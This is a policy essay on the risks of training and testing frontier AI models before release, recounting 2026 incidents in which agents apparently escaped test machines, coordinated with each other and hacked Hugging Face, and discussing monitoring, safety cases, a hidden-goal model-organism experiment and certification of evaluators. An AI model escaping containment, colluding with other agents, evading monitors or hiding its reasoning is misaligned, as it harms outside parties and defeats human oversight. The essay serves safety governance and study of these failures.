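METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued, well before the accidents of 2026, that a powerful model can endanger outsiders while only its developer has it. Someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or agents may pursue goals that nobody gave them. This makes AI models different from cars, for which crash tests make sense because the main danger is to people who use the finished product. The table applies METR's argument to each stage of the work.

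| Work | What can go wrong | What remains after the developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Someone steals the weights | The weights, which someone can still steal |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | An agent escapes its test machine or learns to cheat | The weights, including any bad habits, and any access the agent gained |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | An agent uses the ability on real systems | Damage to those systems and any stolen data |
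| Internal use | Staff misuse the model, or an agent harms company systems or research | Faulty code and corrupted results |
| Release | Customers misuse the model or rely on its errors | Harm already done, plus every downloaded copy if the developer published the weights |

Theft is the hardest of these dangers to end. A company can withdraw a model from its website or tell its staff to stop using it, but as METR points out, the weights still exist after training stops. A thief also gets the model without the company's filters. If a developer finishes training in January and releases the model in July, it needs to protect the weights for those six months, and a safety test in June would not cover the first five. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models.

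Using unreleased models for AI research creates a slower danger. A model with an undetected tendency to cheat might write training code for its successor or grade the successor's answers. The successor could then acquire the same tendency before anyone outside the company had seen either model. A few people inside the company might also have access to AI capabilities that nobody else knew existed.

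Training and internal use are risky for different reasons, so risk doesn't simply rise from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. Once a model moves to internal use, staff can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By then the model has passed more tests, but it can reach far more than a model in training should be able to.

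METR recommends that developers, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and it still considers testing before release necessary. But testing early doesn't remove the risk from the test itself, which evaluators often run with safeguards off. METR therefore also wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities and avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle.

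### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how hacking tests ended in a real attack. In May and June 2026, the company began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the training environments gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other, but the agents found ways to get both. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and then rebuilt the affected service. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the company resumed its hacking tests.

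The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Of these, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that group accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, and over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July they also had full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

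The attack gained the agents nothing in the test. Most of them already had the correct answer but believed the test would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution. When a second agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

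Sharing discoveries affects the calculation above because it links one run's failure to another's. If failures were independent, the chance that two particular runs would both fail would be one in a million. But when an agent that gets out can leave instructions for the others, one failure makes many more likely, and the expected number no longer indicates how bad the worst case could be. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded this behaviour, so q was probably rising while the company was measuring what the model could do.

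OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and had gone to law enforcement.

Anthropic also revealed that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That makes it harder to blame the July attack on one company's habits. The two disclosures don't establish how often containment fails, because we would also need to know how many runs stayed contained.

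### The pauses and the September escape

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It slowed down partly because Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking.

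OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If the 10,000 test runs in the example took $1 million of computing, monitoring would add $200,000, or $20,000 for each of the 10 expected failures. That would clearly be worth the money if each failure cost $10 million and monitoring prevented even a small part of the damage, but not if each failure cost $100.

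Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that another model gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September. The internal model, which was still in training, was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It used a configuration error to question an outside chatbot, but still failed to identify the person. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and someone began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected an automatic stop, which did not happen. In August it had said that staff should pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that standard applied here, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

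Asking a chatbot questions did little damage, but a model that spent the same time inside a hospital's network might have done a great deal. L in the formula therefore depends on the speed of the response as well as the model's ability. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after July were not enough. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

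In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not one of the models whose training it had paused. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Cancelling the release protected customers from those faults, but the risks of development remain because OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning.

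### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes making structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that operators in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, which are arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Requiring such arguments during training is less familiar, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already held that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

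The procedure has several steps, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out for readers of a Chinese financial news site:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
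4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.
6. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

One technical recommendation, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders saw it, training might reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the model could learn to keep its real plans out of the text that monitors read.

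The fifth step might have prevented the July attack. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, and an internal team noticed such access around then. Under the September guidelines, a containment failure like this should lead to reopening the safety case and pausing the affected runs. That would have worked only if the team had recognised that the access was significant and told the people in charge. The fourth step would have helped less in September, because a person did promptly begin to review that alert, which is easier than deciding to stop an expensive run.

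A safety case can't demonstrate a very low failure rate by counting successful runs, so engineers usually add barriers. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 runs and fail independently, both fail once in a million, so the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs falls from 10 to 0.01. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two separate layers and says either would have prevented it. But unlike an equipment fault, a capable agent that gets past one barrier will look for a way past the next. The failures are then no longer independent, and the true risk is higher than one in a million by an unknown amount.

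OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. Everyone with a veto works for the company, which may lose business if a training run stops. The proposal to let auditors check the safety case would partly correct this conflict of interest, if they get enough access and can publish an unfavourable conclusion.

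### Training without the internet

OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training, and its models now practise on a stored copy of web content. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) adds that Anthropic had made a similar change for its most capable models two weeks earlier. This directly reduces one part of the risk, what a model can reach, without making the model less capable. However, OpenAI's research infrastructure keeps the connections it needs to operate, according to Exame.

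Before resuming work in October, OpenAI had its own models attack the new barriers. The models found previously unknown flaws, escaped the virtual machines that held them, and found a way to exchange messages while supposedly isolated from each other. The researchers had given them code and hints, so these results don't show how often a model would escape unprompted. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, and the number of new discoveries fell considerably as the campaign went on. It accepts that more capable models may find flaws that today's can't.

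Outside checks have been less reassuring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, reported that OpenAI's monitoring could miss hundreds of a model's actions. The South Korean newspaper article *인터넷 끊어도 스스로 접속한 AI… 오픈AI 훈련 11일간 멈췄다* (서울신문, 2026) adds that OpenAI says it has fixed the problem, but that the two organisations have not tested the improved system.

That finding qualifies an encouraging result from OpenAI, which replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test machines and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied the incident and used what it learned to improve its detection of such behaviour,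 so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new attack.

In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system that can stop a research model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a model is about to produce output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, and if Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification, so OpenAI has put at least part of the September guidelines into practice. Because the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to intervene, Control Room would not have shortened the September incident much unless the monitor or the reviewer had decided to intervene sooner.

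### Would ordinary security have been enough?

A sceptic could reply that the accidents of 2026 are a matter for competent engineers and don't call for a new law about AI. Companies have run dangerous software in isolated environments for decades, the sceptic would say, and if they configure a test badly, they should fix it, apologise and pay for the damage.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July incident. The September escape began with a configuration error, a kind of mistake that security teams routinely correct. The remedies are familiar: better isolation, fewer shared services, fuller logs and someone on call who can switch the system off. Computer-crime and liability law already applied to an attack on Hugging Face, although it is unclear who would be held responsible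 for an attack that no human ordered.

Still, ordinary security mostly assumes that the danger comes from an outsider or a dishonest employee. In July the danger came from the work itself, and from behaviour that training had strengthened. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Stronger security would have made the escape harder, but the agents would still have looked for a way out. The September escape also came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its security.

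The sceptic is therefore right about many of the remedies but less convincing on whether companies will adopt them without a legal duty. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions and no way to inspect them. A developer that slows down to protect strangers puts itself at a disadvantage. In a post covered by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other companies had comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Companies do hold back voluntarily, but each decides how much and for how long.

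Liability would encourage more care, and it might be enough for an accident the size of July's. But it works badly when the damage could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims can't find out who harmed them. Hugging Face, for example, learned who was behind the attack on it because OpenAI investigated and told the company.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for evidence after an incident. METR and Redwood Research analysed the July incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had begun communicating in May. A legal duty to report escapes and preserve records could let investigators choose the period themselves, without requiring lawmakers to specify a type of test machine.

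### When duties start and how high the threshold is

The incidents are poor evidence about where to set a size threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest AI developers, and any plausible threshold based on revenue or research spending would cover them. OpenAI describes the main model in the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP and may well have been above 10^26, though OpenAI gives no figure. Moving a compute threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would probably not have changed whether the requirements applied.

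When the duties began would have mattered much more than the size threshold. A law that applied above 10^24 FLOP but required safeguards only at release would not have covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A law with a much higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, that required safeguards before a model first used tools in training would have applied in May, provided the model was above that threshold.

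Current laws cover only part of training, testing and internal use, and a company's compliance policy can be limited in the same way. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The development safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* apply regardless of release plans, but only to models at the Critical level. As of July, OpenAI had not given any model that rating.

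The incidents weaken the case for exempting existing models, which rests partly on the belief that work on current systems carries little risk. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, and during the July tests its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But OpenAI was running it on hacking problems with fewer safeguards than customers get, so the episode is weaker evidence about everyday use, and weaker still about a university group studying a small model that can't attack anything. For that group, 10 failures in 10,000 runs may waste no more than a few afternoons.

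Developer size could become relevant again soon. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking ability. A small company could then download a model and repeat the July tests with a fraction of OpenAI's security staff. A containment rule that covered only the largest developers would not apply to that company, even if the rule started early enough.

A duty that applies early also needs a trigger that developers can observe early. Capability tests give the most relevant information, but they require running the model. OpenAI's latest proposal, reported on 1 December, would require companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It would set these levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as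 if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Developers can calculate perplexity during pre-training, before the model has used any tools.

Perplexity has a serious weakness for this purpose because it doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this and says the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published. The behaviour behind the July attack developed during reinforcement learning, so a model could stay at a safe perplexity while becoming much more dangerous. Training compute is just as crude a measure, but a developer knows it in advance and a cloud provider can check it. A rule could set a compute threshold above which models must be contained from their first use of tools, and relax the requirement for models that testers find harmless.

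## Should hazardous testing itself need certification?

A rule requiring containment from a model's first use of tools would apply to evaluators as well as training teams. Legislators could go further and let only approved people or facilities run the most hazardous tests. Whether they should depends on the model and on what the tester does to it. A permit might make sense for work on an unreleased model that can attack networks, but it would waste the time of a student testing a small model that isn't capable of such attacks.

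### What makes a test hazardous

In most evaluations, a tester asks a finished model questions and scores the answers. A test becomes hazardous when the tester makes a capable model more dangerous than the version customers use, or lets it act where it could do damage.

The simplest way to do this is to switch off the filters and use a version of the model that never learned to refuse. A tester can also train the model further to bring out its most dangerous abilities. In *Three types of model organism*, an online discussion of such research, one commenter suggests trying to train a dangerous capability into a current model to see whether this is possible and how hard it is. The reply compares this with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a microbe new abilities to study them, and adds that such training could help forecast what future models will be able to do.

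Other tests look for bad behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes stress tests in which researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then threaten to shut it down or give it a chance to evade oversight. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to deactivate its monitoring 5% of the time when testers led it to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal. Bommasani and colleagues thought such results probably showed no immediate risk.

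Some researchers deliberately build misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers don't want. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, made the case for this work at Anthropic. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals. One of their proposed experiments has four steps:

1. Instruct a model, at the start of every training conversation, to tell users that the AI hates them. Label each conversation as training, and explain that a different label will mean real use.
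2. Let the model reason in private notes that the grader never sees.
3. Train it in the usual way, with rewards for answers that look helpful, harmless and honest.
4. Switch to the label for real use and see whether the model goes back to the hostile goal.

If ordinary training removed the hostile behaviour from every such model, that would be evidence that models are unlikely to turn on their users in practice. If the behaviour survived, researchers could test detection methods on a model they knew to be deceptive. They would then repeat the experiment while giving the model less help, for example by removing the labels so that it had to infer when it was in real use. A later reader of the proposal judged that experiments of this kind had been very fruitful.

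### The risk of building a bad model on purpose

Hubinger and colleagues raise the objection that the research involves "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". In 2023 they replied that even a deceptive model of the time was not capable enough to do serious harm. The best models still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. They also planned only to fine-tune existing models, which they did not expect to add much capability. If nobody released the results, the remaining danger was that a model might manipulate the researchers or break out of its data centre.

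They recommended doing the work early, on the smallest models that could show the failure in question, and revisiting the objection after some progress.

Their reply still works for small models but no longer covers the strongest ones, which have since escaped from test machines and attacked another company. The argument therefore supports a capability threshold, with free experimentation below it and strict containment above.

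Small models can't be used to study every failure, though, because some failures require a model to recognise that it is being tested or to plan a deception over many steps. Banning experiments with capable models would leave those failures unstudied until they appeared by accident, so it is better to contain the experiments than to ban them.

A reviewer should also ask what researchers can learn from a hazardous experiment. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a model instructed to misbehave may do so for different reasons than one that became misaligned in normal training, and that a remedy for the first might not work on the second. If an experiment would produce only a striking demonstration, or if researchers could answer the same question with a smaller model, they have little reason to run it on a model that can attack networks.

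### The case for leaving testers free

Outsiders find faults that developers miss. Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons: thousands of people are willing to test models, far more testers than any company employs; they come from more varied backgrounds; and they have no commercial tie to the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists faults that outside researchers found in released models, including weaknesses in less widely used languages and ways to remove a model's safety training undetected through the company's own fine-tuning service. One discovery can help many developers, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

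Companies already discourage some of this research. Their terms of service generally prohibit attempts to produce harmful output, which safety testers have to make. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Researchers may respond by choosing milder topics, such as harmless text prompts instead of models that use tools. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. But Bommasani and colleagues also conclude, from earlier studies of the companies' terms, that the terms discourage research because they in effect threaten researchers with bans or legal action.

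In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue people who test its released models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. They also propose a technical safe harbour, under which the company would not suspend those people's accounts for the testing. The company could keep criminals from claiming the same protection by letting trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

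Companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute for certification because the company chooses who gets access. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. A government permit could create a similar problem if applicants needed the developer's cooperation to get one, because the developer could exclude its critics by not cooperating.

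Permits would also take up a regulator's time. Suppose 200 research groups each proposed five experiments a year and each proposal took two days to review. The reviews would take 2,000 working days a year, which is the work of about nine full-time reviewers. If only 20 of the 1,000 experiments involved a model that could do serious damage, the reviewers would spend 98% of their time on the others.

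When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model, and requiring universities to get a permit would not stop a criminal from downloading it. This is a good reason to let people test the model as published without a permit. The argument is weaker when a researcher trains the model to be much better at hacking, because that creates a model nobody could previously download. Open models are also getting more capable, so a blanket exemption for them would eventually cover models that can attack networks.

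### The biosafety comparison

The case for restriction above a threshold is that strangers bear the risk of a failed test and have no say in it.

Biologists accept restrictions for the same reason. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, ranging from level 1, where students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench, to level 4, where trained staff handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that biosecurity rules govern internal research whether or not anyone plans to release a product. A similar rule for AI would cover a research model that its developer never intends to sell.

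The comparison with laboratories fails in an important way. Laboratory staff know that a sample contains Ebola before they open the freezer, so they can choose the right room, but evaluators often run a test because nobody knows what the model can do. If the required containment depended on the result, they would learn which containment they needed only after the test.

Gain-of-function research is a closer match because its reviewers also have to judge something that doesn't exist yet. They can start from the known hazards of the original microbe and the likely effects of modifying it. A regulator could similarly presume that a new model is at least as dangerous as its most capable predecessor until tests show otherwise. Some harmless models would spend a few weeks under strict containment, but that is a minor burden if the presumption applies only near the frontier.

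Models also differ from microbes in that a capable agent may search its test machine for software flaws that would let it escape. A facility that safely held last year's model may therefore not hold this year's, even if the facility hasn't changed.

### Who may call themselves an evaluator?

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors. A law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must describe the standards they use, assign staff with the necessary skills and keep their records for ten years. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who worked on the audited subject for the same company in the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, and it must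 publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

The law defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and an auditor as someone who assesses a system on another party's behalf. It therefore doesn't cover a university group that tests a downloaded model for its own research, or a developer that tests its own model. It also has no rule about how to contain a hazardous test.

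A companion law, SB 813, takes effect in January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written before the bill passed, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposing AB 1405. They called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. The warning is fair, given how immature evaluation science is, and AB 1405 partly reflects this by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones are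 available. But a registry can help build a profession by making auditors' methods easier to find and giving people somewhere to report misconduct. The state must keep those reports and share them with other agencies when enforcement requires it, but it doesn't have to publish them.

Federal proposals would give the government more control. Under the discussion draft of June 2026, a Commerce Department office would have licensed verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and revoked licences for misconduct. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposed funding was $300 million over three years for all the office's work. The office could have used its power over standards of practice to require containment.

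Anthropic's draft bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Baker Botts reports that they would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent severe risk. That is too slow to stop an escape. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two days after they began leaving their test machines. An evaluator who saw something similar would need to reach, within minutes, someone who could stop the run.

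The framework behind Anthropic's draft does more to protect evaluators' independence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would give evaluators access to unredacted risk reports and the company's most capable models. They would publish their reviews and could criticise the company freely, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they judge.

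In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a hazardous test as it happened, which an annual auditor can't do. But these pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on whether the evaluators can see every run, order a stop and publish what they find without the company's permission.

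### Competence and containment need separate certificates

Most of these schemes address whether outsiders can trust an evaluator's conclusions. Keeping a dangerous model inside the test machines is a separate skill. An expert with poor containment may be the most dangerous tester, because they bring out the model's full abilities on machines that can't hold it. A beginner in a sealed facility endangers nobody but may wrongly report that the model is harmless.

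An examiner might certify evaluators' competence by giving them a model with a hidden ability and seeing whether they find it. An inspector would certify containment by checking the facility's isolation, access controls and monitoring, and how quickly it can stop a test, mostly with existing security methods. A stronger model may defeat the same barriers, so certificates need an expiry condition tied to model capability as well as an expiry date.

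Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. A containment certificate could likewise name the most capable model the inspectors considered, and lapse when the facility receives a more capable one.

Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, overseen by a body that can revoke accreditation. Containment could be one of the specialties. They would protect good-faith researchers with safe harbours that apply only if they follow established good practice. For low-risk work, a safe harbour is better than a permit because a researcher could start without waiting for approval and would lose the protection only by being careless.

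The registries have a larger gap because a rule about outside evaluators would not have applied to the July incident, where the developer ran the test. A containment rule should cover developers first, because they have the most capable models, run the most copies of them and can switch off every safeguard. Outsiders with small models attract more suspicion but have fewer resources.

### An illustrative scheme

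The following scheme is an invented illustration. It has three tiers, based on how much damage the model could do if containment failed.

| | University group with a small open model | Contractor with an unreleased frontier model | Developer testing with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting presumption | Harmless, if it fails a cheap hacking test | As dangerous as its most capable predecessor | Same as for the contractor, with no allowance for filters |
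| Competence certificate | None | Required | None for internal tests; required for the outside observer |
| Containment | No internet access while the model uses tools | Facility certified in advance | Certified facility with two separate barriers |
| Outside check | None | Inspection of the facility | Observer who sees every run and can stop it |
| Event that triggers a pause | The model passes the hacking test | Results exceed the level on the certificate | Any serious alert that nobody resolves within 15 minutes |

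Suppose the university group uses a model with eight billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens. Training took about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP (using the formula C ≈ 6ND), less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The group wants to train the model to deceive its users. It tests the model on 40 simple hacking exercises before and after this extra training. The regulator has set a limit of ten successes, and the model solves two exercises before and three after, so the group can continue without a permit. If a later experiment on hacking raised the score to 14, the group would have to stop, keep the new weights private and move the work to a certified facility.

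A contractor has two weeks to test a new model whose predecessor could break into well-defended systems. If the regulator took ten days to approve each test, the contractor would lose most of that time, so the regulator certifies the facility beforehand instead of reviewing individual tests. The contractor could work at the developer's site to keep the weights there, while keeping its own records and the right to publish its conclusions.

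The developer runs 500 agents at once, with refusals and filters off. The run stops automatically if an alert goes unresolved for 15 minutes, during which the agents do a combined 125 hours of work. Without the automatic stop, they would do 1,250 hours of work if staff took two and a half hours to act. A person can also stop the run sooner. The observer's employer must not depend on the developer for its income, and the observer can report an escape to the regulator without the developer's permission.

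The cheap hacking test could miss an ability if the group elicited it badly, so the regulator would have to retest a sample of models using better methods. There might also be so few certified facilities that their owners could decide which critics get to work on dangerous models. A government could run a shared facility and reserve places for academics, much as it might give them time on a public supercomputer. Academics could study dangerous open models there without the developer's consent, but they would still need a right of access to study unreleased ones.
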